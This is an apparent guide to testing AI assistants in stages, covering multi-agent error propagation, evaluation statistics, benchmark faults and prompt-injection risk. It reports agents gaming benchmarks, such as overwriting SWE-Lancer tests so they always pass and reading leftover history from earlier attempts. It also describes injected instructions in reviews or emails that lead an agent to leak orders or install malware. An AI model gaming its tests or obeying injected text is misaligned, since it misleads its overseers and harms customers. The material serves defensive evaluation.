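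The likely explanation is that agents with the right date can outvote or correct one with the wrong date, but if they all have the wrong date, their agreement is no evidence that the date is right. The shop's outdated returns policy is a shared error, so adding more agents that read it gives no protection.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of individual agents could predict how a whole team would react. They compared each agent's input in the normal run with its input in the corrupted run, and did the same for its output. A model scored the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error, including factual errors and invented content. From many such pairs, they estimated how strongly each agent passes on a change. With only one kind of error, the relation is

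$$x_{\text{out}} = m\,x_{\text{in}}.$$

An agent with $m = 0.5$ halves the change it receives. In a chain of agents with $m$ values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the share of the original change that reaches the answer is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. If a second path through the team passes on 0.2, the method adds the two shares and predicts 0.56. The full version replaces $m$ with a table of numbers, because an agent may turn one kind of error into another, such as a factual error into invented content. It also estimates how each agent's input combines the source text with earlier messages.

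The predictions ranked the conditions well. Their average rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that related the first input directly to the final answer and ignored the intermediate agents. The predictions were much less useful for judging the size of the change in an answer. Their average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method. The predictions also estimate only how much an answer will change, not whether it will be wrong. The model that scored the differences for this test had access to information about the planted error, though it was instructed to ignore it.

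Testing agents one at a time can reveal a good deal about the team, but only if the tests include bad inputs. A worker that is 95 percent accurate on clean documents may copy every error it receives, while one that is 90 percent accurate may catch half. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates. Their agents had no tools and followed fixed designs, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an orchestrator that creates new jobs as it runs.

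### When a checking agent helps

Developers often respond to such errors by adding an agent that checks the others. To catch an error like the outdated returns policy, the checker needs its own evidence. It could open the current returns page, query the payment records or run a calculation again.

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), agents each held part of the information needed for a task and had to cooperate. Adding a verifier based on the task's environment raised success by 10 to 40 percentage points. Misunderstandings of the rules, which the verifier was meant to catch, fell the most.

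A new agent might also help without new evidence, because it hasn't followed the worker's reasoning and may read the same text differently. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats this as a hypothesis and proposes a test: give the worker and a new agent the same checking prompt on the same outputs, and compare which errors each one catches. Until someone has run this test on a given system, a second reading of the same evidence is a weak safeguard.

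The most detailed measurements concern agents that check their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution in a fresh copy of the environment, and ran the official tests on it so that they could compare the agent's verdict with the test results.

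The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 percent of runs but caught only 61 percent of the wrong ones. When they reported an error, they were right 93 percent of the time, but they repaired only 49 percent of the errors they had correctly found. Only 52 percent of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct.

That last figure depends on the quality of the work as well as the quality of the check. By these averages, only about 31 percent of the first solutions were right. If a check with the same rates of misses and false alarms examined work that was 80 percent right, about 90 percent of what it passed would be correct. A team should measure how many wrong answers its checker catches, as well as how often an approved answer is right. Checking was still worthwhile for these agents. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the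 last, though the further work in that period may have helped in other ways.

Wrong approvals are also common in runs that fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri's labels to three newer models and found incorrect checks in 66 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 94 and 50 percent. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, since an agent that approves a wrong final answer has checked it incorrectly.

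Checking only the cases on which workers disagree can fail when the workers share bad evidence, though it seems a sensible way to use a limited budget. In Krishnamaneni's model, nine workers vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in 2 percent of cases. But in a tenth of cases the workers share bad evidence and each is wrong 80 percent of the time, which raises the majority's overall error rate to almost 12 percent.

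With a checker that errs 2 percent of the time, checking close votes reduced the error rate to 7.93 percent, compared with 9.06 percent for the same number of random checks. When the bad evidence misled workers 90 percent of the time, checking close votes did worse than random checks, with an error rate of 9.98 percent against 9.41. Stronger bad evidence produces larger wrong majorities, which are missed when checks go to close votes. Choosing cases by how much error each check was expected to remove did best, at 6.73 percent, but this requires a good estimate of how often the evidence is bad. A team without that estimate should also check some unanimous answers.

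### Where the design puts its checks

A checker can catch errors only in the work it sees, and how the agents coordinate determines what it sees. Anthropic's April 2026 post on coordination describes five patterns. The simplest pairs a generator with a verifier, a checker that reviews every draft before it leaves the system and either accepts it or returns it with comments. A checker told only to decide whether the work is good will approve almost anything, so it needs specific criteria, such as whether a reply addresses every issue the customer raised. The system also needs a limit on the number of rounds, and a person or other fallback to take over when the generator can't satisfy the checker.

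When an orchestrator uses temporary workers, the natural time to check their work is when they return results. Only the orchestrator can detect when one worker's finding affects another's job, and it has to do this from summaries. In Anthropic's agent teams, workers run for longer and share little along the way, so two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file. The essential check for these teams is a test of the combined work at the end. In Anthropic's example of moving a large program to a new framework, each worker tests its own part, and the coordinator then tests the whole.

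The other two patterns have no orchestrator to read the results. On a message bus, a router sends each message to the agents that handle its topic. If the router drops or misdirects a message, the work doesn't get done but nothing crashes, so the system has to compare the jobs received with the jobs finished. With shared state, all the agents read and write a common store. This avoids the loss of detail in summaries, but it can turn one agent's mistake into a shared error, the more damaging kind in Yu's experiment. Checking what enters the store is worth more than checking the final answer, because by the time there is a final answer, other agents may have built on the mistake.

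### Testing the team

Each handover needs its own test. Developers can list the facts and restrictions that the receiving agent needs, run the task, and check whether the handover message includes them. When a job fails, the method in *AppSci-Bench* quickly shows whether the orchestrator never had a needed fact, had it but didn't pass it on, or passed it to a worker that still made the mistake. The fixes are, respectively, a better question to the user, a better handover, and a better worker.

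A note can contain everything on the list and still be of little use to the next agent. To measure its value, developers can have the agent do the job with no note, with the note and with the full record, and calculate

$$\frac{\text{score with note} - \text{score with nothing}}{\text{score with full record} - \text{score with nothing}}.$$

If an agent scores 40 percent with nothing, 60 percent with the note and 80 percent with the full information, the note carries half of the useful information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends testing the agent with nothing because it might work out much of the answer unaided, which would make a poor note look good. The paper also recommends scores that give credit for partial progress.

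The next test is to corrupt messages on purpose. The developers might change the supplier's name in one worker's report, then make the same change in the delivery records that every agent reads. The first change tests whether the agents can correct a local error, and the second tests whether any part of the system has independent evidence. If the system has a checker, the developers should give it both versions, along with correct work to measure its false alarms.

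Tests of how the orchestrator handles conflicting results need cases in which different agents are right. In one case, the complaints worker reports 400 returns and the deliveries worker reports 250, and the orchestrator should find out why before it uses either number. In another, a worker returns a true fact that contradicts what the model is likely to have learned in training, such as the date of the novel. Averaging the conflicting results or choosing the more familiar one should count as a failure, even when the final answer happens to be right.

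The developers should also make a worker fail, as they did with each tool. The most important cases are a half-finished job and a plausible wrong value. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. If the deliveries worker never finishes, the manager should learn from the final report that nobody compared the suppliers.

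Developers then need to compare the whole team of agents with a single agent on the same cases and at the same cost. They should grade the final result themselves, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed multi-agent runs often finish without any error message. They also shouldn't rely on one model to explain the failures. The judge models in *MAESTRO* disagreed about the causes, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another set of 148 annotated records on which the best model scored 11 percent at diagnosis. A person will learn the most from reading the cases that the single agent got right and the team got wrong, starting with the messages between the agents.

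## Testing a stage before adding the next

Developers decide whether to keep a new layer by using a gate, which is a test with a pass mark set before they see any results. Setting the mark in advance stops them from talking themselves into keeping a layer because they have already built it. They first write the tasks and set the pass mark, then measure the current stage and sort its failures by cause. Next, they add the one layer that addresses the most common cause, rerun all the tasks, and keep the layer only if the results meet the pass mark.

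### Writing the tasks and the pass mark

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The shop could take them from its support queue and the checks its developers already make by hand before a release. Two experts should independently agree on whether a result passes. Each task also needs a reference solution, a known correct result that passes the grader, to show that the task is possible. Some tasks should check that the assistant doesn't act when it doesn't need to. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included some questions that needed a search and some that didn't, because a test with only the first kind rewards a model for always searching.

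A set of 50 tasks can detect only a large change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of tasks $n$ needed to compare two systems on the same tasks:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two systems' true success rates varies from task to task. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each system's results vary between attempts at the same task, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts. The $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference.

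In one of Miller's examples, with no variation between attempts, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions. With his figures for systems that do vary, the smallest difference that 50 tasks attempted once each would reliably detect is about 26 points. Ten attempts at each task would reduce that to 15 points, but more attempts can't remove $\omega^2$, so the team eventually needs more tasks. Anthropic's advice still makes sense for early work, when one change may take an assistant from 40 to 70 percent, but it is poor advice for deciding whether to move from one stage to the next when both work fairly well.

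The pass mark should cover more than the success rate. The shop might require a gain that would rarely occur by chance, a cost per extra success below the cost of an employee's time, and no refunds issued on the wrong order. The developers should also decide how to score runs that time out or cheat.

Developers need two sets of tasks, one to use while building a stage and one to hold back for testing whether it is ready for the next. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that many public agent benchmarks had an inadequate held-out set or none, so developers can unintentionally fit their agents to the test.

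### From failures to one new layer

Suppose the shop has 400 gate tasks, and its refund workflow solves 312 of them, or 78 percent. The developers have already corrected the documents and the tool descriptions. Of the 88 remaining failures, 50 come from situations the developers never planned for, and the other 38 have various causes. An agent could plausibly handle those 50.

This count also sets a rough limit on what the agent can add. If the agent solved all 50 tasks and changed nothing else, the shop would reach 362 tasks, or 90.5 percent. A shop that needed 95 percent would know before building the agent that it probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

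When developers test a new layer, they should change only that layer. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that did this. Every version ran the same agent loop, and the software checked for the same four situations: repeated failures, lack of progress, a request to finish, and every tenth step. The added layer was a controller, an extra model the system could call during a run. It raised costs without improving success, and a difference in the loop can't explain the extra cost. Logs of which company's servers handled each model call also showed a similar mix in every version.

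When developers test a new stage, they should rerun the previous stage in the same period instead of relying on its old results. If they tested the workflow in June and the agent in September, the model, the documents or the tools may have changed in between. They should run both stages on all the tasks, including the ones that earlier stages had to pass.

### One gate in full

The agent solves 328 of the 400 tasks (82 percent), including 36 that the workflow failed, but it fails 20 that the workflow solved.

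| | Agent solves | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow solves | 292 | 20 |
| Workflow fails | 36 | 52 |

An unpaired test uses only the two totals, as if the two systems had attempted different tasks. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{400}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{400}} = 0.028.$$

The gain of 4 points is about 1.4 standard errors. If the two stages were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 16 percent of the time ($p \approx 0.16$). That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the gain is not statistically significant.

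McNemar's test, a paired test for results that are either right or wrong, looks only at the 56 tasks on which the stages differ. If the stages were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{36-20}{\sqrt{36+20}} = 2.14,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.03$. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives about 0.04.

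The two tests differ because the tasks that are hard for one stage are mostly hard for the other. This shared variation in difficulty adds noise to an unpaired test, but a paired test removes it by comparing the stages task by task. In this example, a paired test on 400 tasks is as informative as an unpaired test on about 920. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practical, since they require no extra runs when both systems attempt the same tasks.

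The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain of about 0.4 to 7.6 points. If the true gain were exactly 4 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 57 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 680 tasks. A layer that fails the test may therefore still be useful, so developers should report the confidence interval as well as whether the layer passed.

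The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the developers wrote 100 situations and worded each in four ways, the four versions will tend to pass or fail together. Miller found that correctly allowing for such groups made the standard errors on three public tests between 1.1 and 3 times as large. If it doubled the standard error here, the $p$-value would rise to about 0.28.

Developers sometimes lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to make test results more consistent. Miller advises against this unless the product will also use the lower setting. A model that answered one question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent might now always get the first right and the second wrong. The results would vary less between runs, but the score would depend more on which questions were in the test.

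### The lost tasks and the cost

The agent fails 20 of the 312 tasks that the workflow solved, or about 6 percent. The developers should rerun those 20 several times with both stages. If the agent sometimes solves a task, the original failure may have been bad luck, but if it never does, it has probably lost an ability that the workflow had. The reruns shouldn't replace the original scores, because the developers picked these tasks for their bad results and some would improve on a second attempt by chance.

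The next question is whether the gain is worth the money. If the workflow costs $0.10 a task and the agent $0.40, the agent adds $120 over 400 tasks. It solves 16 more of them, so each extra success costs

$$\frac{\$120}{16} = \$7.50.$$

The average cost per success rises only from 13 to 49 cents, which makes the agent look much cheaper than it is. Each extra success costs an estimated $7.50, but the confidence interval for the gain allows a range from about $4 to $85.

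If each failure costs $12 in employee time, the 16 extra successes save $192. After $120 in running costs, the shop is $72 better off, so the agent seems to pay for itself.

That calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which is why someone has to read the 20 lost tasks one by one. Suppose that in 17 of them the agent gave up and passed the request to an employee, but in the other three it refunded the wrong order, and each mistake cost the shop $80. The 36 gains save $432. The losses cost

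$$17\times\$12 + 3\times\$80 = \$444.$$

The shop now loses $12 before it pays the extra $120 to run the agent, so the agent should fail the gate even though the number of successes has not changed.

The same reasoning applies to partial success. Anthropic recommends giving some credit to a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. An employee can finish that case faster than one in which the agent did nothing useful. For the gate, the developers could score each result by how much it would cost the shop to fix.

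### Harms too rare to appear in a test

The developers might respond by adding a check to the refund tool and then running 300 new refund requests. If none of the 300 runs contains a harmful action, the result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that harmful actions never happen. If the chance of harm in each run is $h$, the chance of seeing none is

$$(1-h)^{300}.$$

This equals 5 percent when $h$ is about 1 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, the rate is at most about 1 percent. A shop that issues 10,000 refunds a year could still issue up to about 100 harmful ones.

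With $n$ runs and no harm, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 harmless runs. If one of the 300 runs had caused harm, the bound would have been about 1.6 percent. The runs also need to resemble real use and differ from one another. Ten runs of each of 30 situations would reveal little about a thirty-first, and a bound for ordinary customers doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for a request that causes harm.

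Ruling out a severe harm by testing the model takes a lot of work. If code blocks any refund larger than the amount the customer paid, the shop no longer has to estimate how often the model would attempt one. Developers still have to test the code, but that takes much less work.

### Passing by luck

A system that grows from a plain model to a team of agents goes through four gates. Suppose that none of the four layers helps, and that a useless layer has a 5 percent chance of passing a gate. The chance that at least one of them passes is

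$$1-0.95^4 = 0.185,$$

or about 19 percent. This is the upper end. McNemar's test as used above is two-sided, so half of its false alarms are apparent losses, and those wouldn't lead anyone to keep a layer. Counting only apparent gains, the chance is about 10 percent.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent equally among the four gates and require a $p$-value below 0.0125 at each one. The refund agent's result of 0.03 would fail. But the stricter threshold also rejects more of the layers that help. With 400 tasks, the chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points falls from 57 to about 36 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would take about 960 tasks. A company that can easily remove a layer later may reasonably accept a higher risk of a false promotion, but one about to reorganize its support staff around the agent should probably ask for the stronger evidence.

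*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* handles multiple comparisons differently. It names one main comparison in advance, tests it at the ordinary significance level, and applies the Holm method to the other three. Holm compares the smallest of the three $p$-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Because the method needs all three $p$-values at once, it is better for choosing among three versions of a layer than for gates that come months apart.

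The more common danger is using the same gate too many times. Developers whose agent fails will change the prompt and test it again. If each of 20 useless versions had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. The true figure is lower because the versions will share many failures, but the developers will also start to write prompts that suit the gate tasks. They should use the development tasks while revising and the gate tasks only once. In the example, the developers learned what to repair from the three wrong refunds, so they need other tasks as well to test the repair.

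### The same budget for the simpler stage

As with teams of agents, the simpler stage needs to be tested at the new stage's budget. Here that means running the workflow at $0.40 a task, four times its present cost. This control overturns many results that otherwise look sound.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collected comparisons between multi-agent systems and simpler ones from nine published studies. Some of the studies compared a team of agents with both a single answer from one model and several independent answers combined by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. The team beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 it did no better than the combined answers.

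Only about 15 of the 53 leads were clearly larger than chance would explain, so many of them might not have survived a repeat of the original test either. Six of the nine studies also set out to check earlier claims about such systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not present the nine as a random sample. The 43 percent figure therefore describes this collection, not the whole field.

In one of the studies, a single answer was correct 67.0 percent of the time on average, five agents that debated reached 71.5 percent, and a simple vote among five answers reached 74.7 percent. The vote used the answers the agents gave before debating, so it must have taken less compute than the debate. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would have made the debate look useful.

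Developers can sometimes draw conclusions from systems with unequal budgets, depending on which one cost more. They can credit a gain to the new design only if the simpler system cost at least as much. To show that the design adds nothing, they need a simpler system that did at least as well and cost no more. Suppose a $0.40 agent solves 328 tasks. If a $0.30 workflow solves 330, the results give no reason to prefer the agent. If the workflow solves 320, the developers can't yet tell whether the agent's design helped, because the workflow might have matched the agent with another 10 cents.

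For refunds, the workflow can make more attempts by proposing four actions, having code compare them, and carrying out only the action that most of the proposals share. The developers can also try longer reasoning or a better prompt. They should use the development tasks to choose among these options, because picking the best of several on the gate tasks would inflate the workflow's score, just as repeated tries inflate the agent's.

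Simple ways of spending more on model calls have done well against elaborate agents before. Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate coding agents with simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method, "warming", asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, and made the answers slightly more random each time. Another started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one only after a failure. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the three agents cost over 50 percent more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the problems are easy by current standards, so the result is mainly a reason to include these simple methods as controls.

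More attempts don't always help. *EvoMAS* (2026) presents a method that automatically searches for good team designs, and compares the resulting teams with single agents on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 33.6 percent of the problems with 2.3 million tokens, and the same share when it ran repeatedly until it had used 29 million. Choosing the best of ten runs raised that only to 37.8 percent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the evolved teams still led by 7.7 points at a matched budget. A gain that remains when budgets are matched is much better evidence for the new layer.

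Beating a baseline that uses about as many tokens still doesn't show which part of a new layer helped. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents running Llama-3.1-8B different pieces of evidence about four candidates. The evidence they all saw favored a wrong candidate, so they had to share the rest to find the right one. After a debate, the agents were right 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a vote among 30 separate answers that used almost as many tokens. The content of the agents' messages apparently didn't produce this gain, because when the software replaced them with messages about other questions, accuracy was 24.8 percent, about the same as guessing among the four. The runs with replaced messages used 48 percent more tokens, so the comparison is not exact. A single model call with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604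 for the debate.

The debate beat its equal-budget control, but the agents' messages were evidently not solving the problem. For a real system, the most useful control may be the simplest one, a single prompt containing all the information.

### Faults in the tests themselves

These calculations assume that the tests grade correctly. Some faults affect both stages alike. If a test rejects every correct answer, both stages fail the task, and it counts among the 52 that neither solves. If a model has seen the answer in training, both stages may solve the task, and it then counts among the 292 that both solve. Such faults change the success rates and leave fewer tasks that can show a difference between the stages, but they don't add to the 36 gains or the 20 losses.

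OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the solution that the task hadn't specified, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in one task's description. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the task. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, since OpenAI audited the ones most likely to be broken.

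OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from their descriptions. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was required by the tests but not by the task, and linked it to the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. Software agents and a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and engineers who examined the same suspicious tasks found 249. Models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored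 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes, so a high score doesn't show that the tests are sound.

Faults that affect the two stages differently are more dangerous at a gate, because they create false gains and losses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist and applies it to ten popular agent benchmarks. The checklist covers whether a system can pass a task only by having the ability being tested, and whether the grader passes a result only when the task is complete. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults on the first point, seven had faults on the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

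In 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the request is against the rules, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed those tasks and scored higher overall than an agent using GPT-4o. If 60 of the shop's 400 tasks were refunds that the assistant should refuse, an assistant that never replied would score 15 percent. Such tests favor the stage that does less. The developers can find the problem by testing one dummy assistant that does nothing and another that lists every possible answer. They can fix it by also requiring a correct reply.

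Other faults favor the stage that can do more. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, without solving any tasks. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent with access to the files could overwrite them with tests that always passed. A plain model without that access couldn't cheat this way, so comparing the two would show a false gain for the agent. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier attempts. Resetting the database between runs doesn't remove such leftovers, so the developers have to clear them too. They should also read some of the 36 gains, as well as the 20 losses.

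Strict grading can be just as misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce scientific results. Someone at Anthropic then found unclear tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive agent program, the score rose to 95 percent. The new program may account for part of that rise.

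When a model does the grading, its mistakes can create a whole gain. Suppose the workflow and the agent both solve 78 percent of tasks, and the judge correctly passes 97 percent of the right answers from either. It wrongly passes 5 percent of the workflow's wrong answers, but 25 percent of the agent's, because the agent explains itself more persuasively. The judge will report

$$0.78\times0.97+0.22\times0.05 = 76.8\%$$

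for the workflow and

$$0.78\times0.97+0.22\times0.25 = 81.2\%$$

for the agent. This false gain of 4.4 points is larger than the gain in the worked gate. If the judge made both kinds of mistake at the same rates for both stages, it would only make a real difference look slightly smaller.

Developers should therefore compare the judge with human graders separately for each stage, on answers that don't show which stage produced them. Anthropic suggests giving judges a clear scoring guide, using a separate judge for each quality being scored, and letting judges answer "Unknown". Where the result is a changed record, developers can avoid the problem by comparing the database with the expected result.

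Before the gate, the developers should also inspect any tasks that no system has solved. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If someone finds a broken test after seeing the results, the developers should correct it for both stages and rescore every run. Fixing only the tests behind the agent's 20 losses would bias the comparison in the agent's favor.

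### When to run the gate again

A passed gate applies to one combination of model, tools, prompt and documents. A change to any of them can undo the result.

| Change | What may have changed with it | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Success, cost and the kinds of failure | All tasks, for the current stage and the simpler one |
| New or altered tool | The choice between tools, and what the system can damage | All tasks, plus requests for which the new tool is wrong |
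| New prompt | Behavior that the edit wasn't meant to affect | All tasks |
| New documents | The correct answers as well as the system's answers | All tasks that use the documents, after updating the answers, plus safety tests |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that quotes the new rule will fail every test whose expected answer is still 30 days. The first row includes the simpler stage because a stronger model may work without the layer that an older model needed.

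Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), a notice for a recorded event, claims that most teams with agents in use can't tell whether a new model improves their product. It gives no figures, and the event promotes Anthropic's advice on the subject, but the claim fits the interviews in which 15 of 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases. Retesting can be quick with such a set. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built tests that replay real users' projects. The tests measure quality, cost, delay and errors in under six hours for each change of model, according to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026).

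Anthropic's guide recommends keeping two sets of tasks: those the system can't yet do well, and a regression set of those it should always be able to do. Tasks move from the first set to the second as the system learns to solve them. If they all move and no harder tasks replace them, the tests can no longer show improvement. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single requests, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex work.

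The regression set should have a pass rate of nearly 100 percent, but a rule that any failure blocks a release would be too strict. If an unchanged system passes each of 100 tasks 99 percent of the time, it passes all of them in only 37 percent of complete runs. The developers could rerun each failed task once and block the release only if it fails again. An unchanged system would then be blocked about 1 percent of the time. However, a task whose pass rate had dropped from 99 percent to 50 percent would block only one release in four, so the developers should also record first failures.

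## Access, attacks and release into live use

Adding a stage can let an assistant do far more damage even if it fails no more often, because the new stage usually gives it access to something it couldn't reach before. The table uses invented costs and applies the same error rate to all five stages. The shop handles 10,000 requests a year and 1 percent go wrong, so there are 100 errors a year at every stage.

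| Stage | What one error can do | Cost of one error | Cost of 100 errors | Error rate that keeps the yearly cost at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Put a wrong sentence in a reply | $2 | $200 | 5% |
| Retrieval | Show a customer somebody else's invoice | $50 | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Tools | Pay the wrong person | $80 | $8,000 | 0.125% |
| Single agent | Refund, cancel and reorder before anyone looks | $300 | $30,000 | 0.033% |
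| Multi-agent system | Pass a wrong instruction to agents that order stock | $1,000 | $100,000 | 0.01% |

For a yearly budget $B$, $N$ requests and a cost of $h$ per error, the last column is

$$e = \frac{B}{Nh}.$$

The shop would struggle to prove the lower rates by testing. Since $n$ runs without harm put an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate, the tool stage would need 2,400 such runs and the multi-agent stage 30,000. Reducing the harm from each error is often easier than showing that errors are so rare.

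The stage is only a rough guide to how much harm a mistake can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that make a mistake more harmful, including access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, permission to change records, and changes that are hard to reverse. Retrieval from public help pages leaks nothing private, while retrieval from medical files could do more harm than issuing a wrong refund. The framework also lists factors that make mistakes more likely, such as autonomy and complex tasks. Access to outside systems is on both lists because it exposes the model to text written by strangers and allows company data to leak.

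The harm an agent does also depends on how long it runs before somebody notices a problem. An agent that issues one wrong $80 refund a minute for six hours pays out $28,800. If code limits it to ten refunds an hour, the loss over the same period is at most $4,800, even if the agent is no more accurate.

### Text that a model obeys by mistake

The errors described so far are accidental, but some people will try to cause them. A model reads its developers' instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but it may still treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, and the attacker may be someone other than the person using the assistant.

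The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a malicious message that causes an email-monitoring agent to download harmful software. The agencies recommend filtering inputs, ranking instructions clearly and considering how far each source can be trusted. They expect input controls to only partly reduce many common risks.

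Each stage changes who can attempt a prompt injection and what the attack can achieve. With a plain model, the hostile text has to come through the prompt, usually from the user. With retrieval, it can also come from anyone who can write in the document collection, which might include customers who post product reviews. With tools, the model can act on the injected instruction. In a multi-agent system, one agent may repeat the instruction to another agent that trusts it.

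Testers measure an attack success rate by giving an agent an ordinary task, putting a hostile instruction in something it will read, and checking whether it takes the forbidden action. They also need to measure how often the agent completes its ordinary tasks, with and without the attack, because an agent that does nothing would pass every security test.

A low attack success rate can still mean a high risk, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures may be too high if the same text fails every time, or too low if the attacker learns from each failure. An average rate of 2 percent over 50 situations might also mean that the attack always works in one situation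 and never in the others, and a determined attacker would look for the one where it works.

Research on these attacks is uneven. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defenses by 3.9 to 1. About 66 percent of the papers concerned the model's inputs, including prompt injection, while 4.7 percent, or about four papers, concerned its actions, such as the misuse of tools. The gap between inputs and actions may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the review classified each paper by its main vulnerability, and an injection paper can still measure a harmful action. The papers' average score for relevance to real use was 2.9 out of 5, the lowest of the review's four quality scores.

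The cyber agencies warn that the results of agent security evaluations can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly reflect live conditions. A published attack rate may help the shop choose a model, but the shop still has to test attacks on its own assistant, with its own tools and documents, before relying on it.

### Safe parts that become unsafe together

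A successful prompt injection leaks data only if the assistant can read something private and has a way to send it out. Three tools that each look harmless can together make such a leak possible if one brings in untrusted text, another reads private data and the third sends data out.

| Tool | Reads private data | Reads untrusted text | Sends information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Yes | No | No |
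| Search of product reviews | No | Yes | No |
| Email to any address | No | No | Yes |

If an assistant can look up customers' orders, read reviews and send email, a stranger's review could cause it to email those orders to the stranger. Without access to the reviews, the assistant could still email the wrong person, but not because of instructions in a review. Without email, it could follow the instructions in a hostile review but would have no obvious way to send the orders to the reviewer. Each tool could have passed its own security test, and the email tool may have been safe for months before somebody added the reviews.

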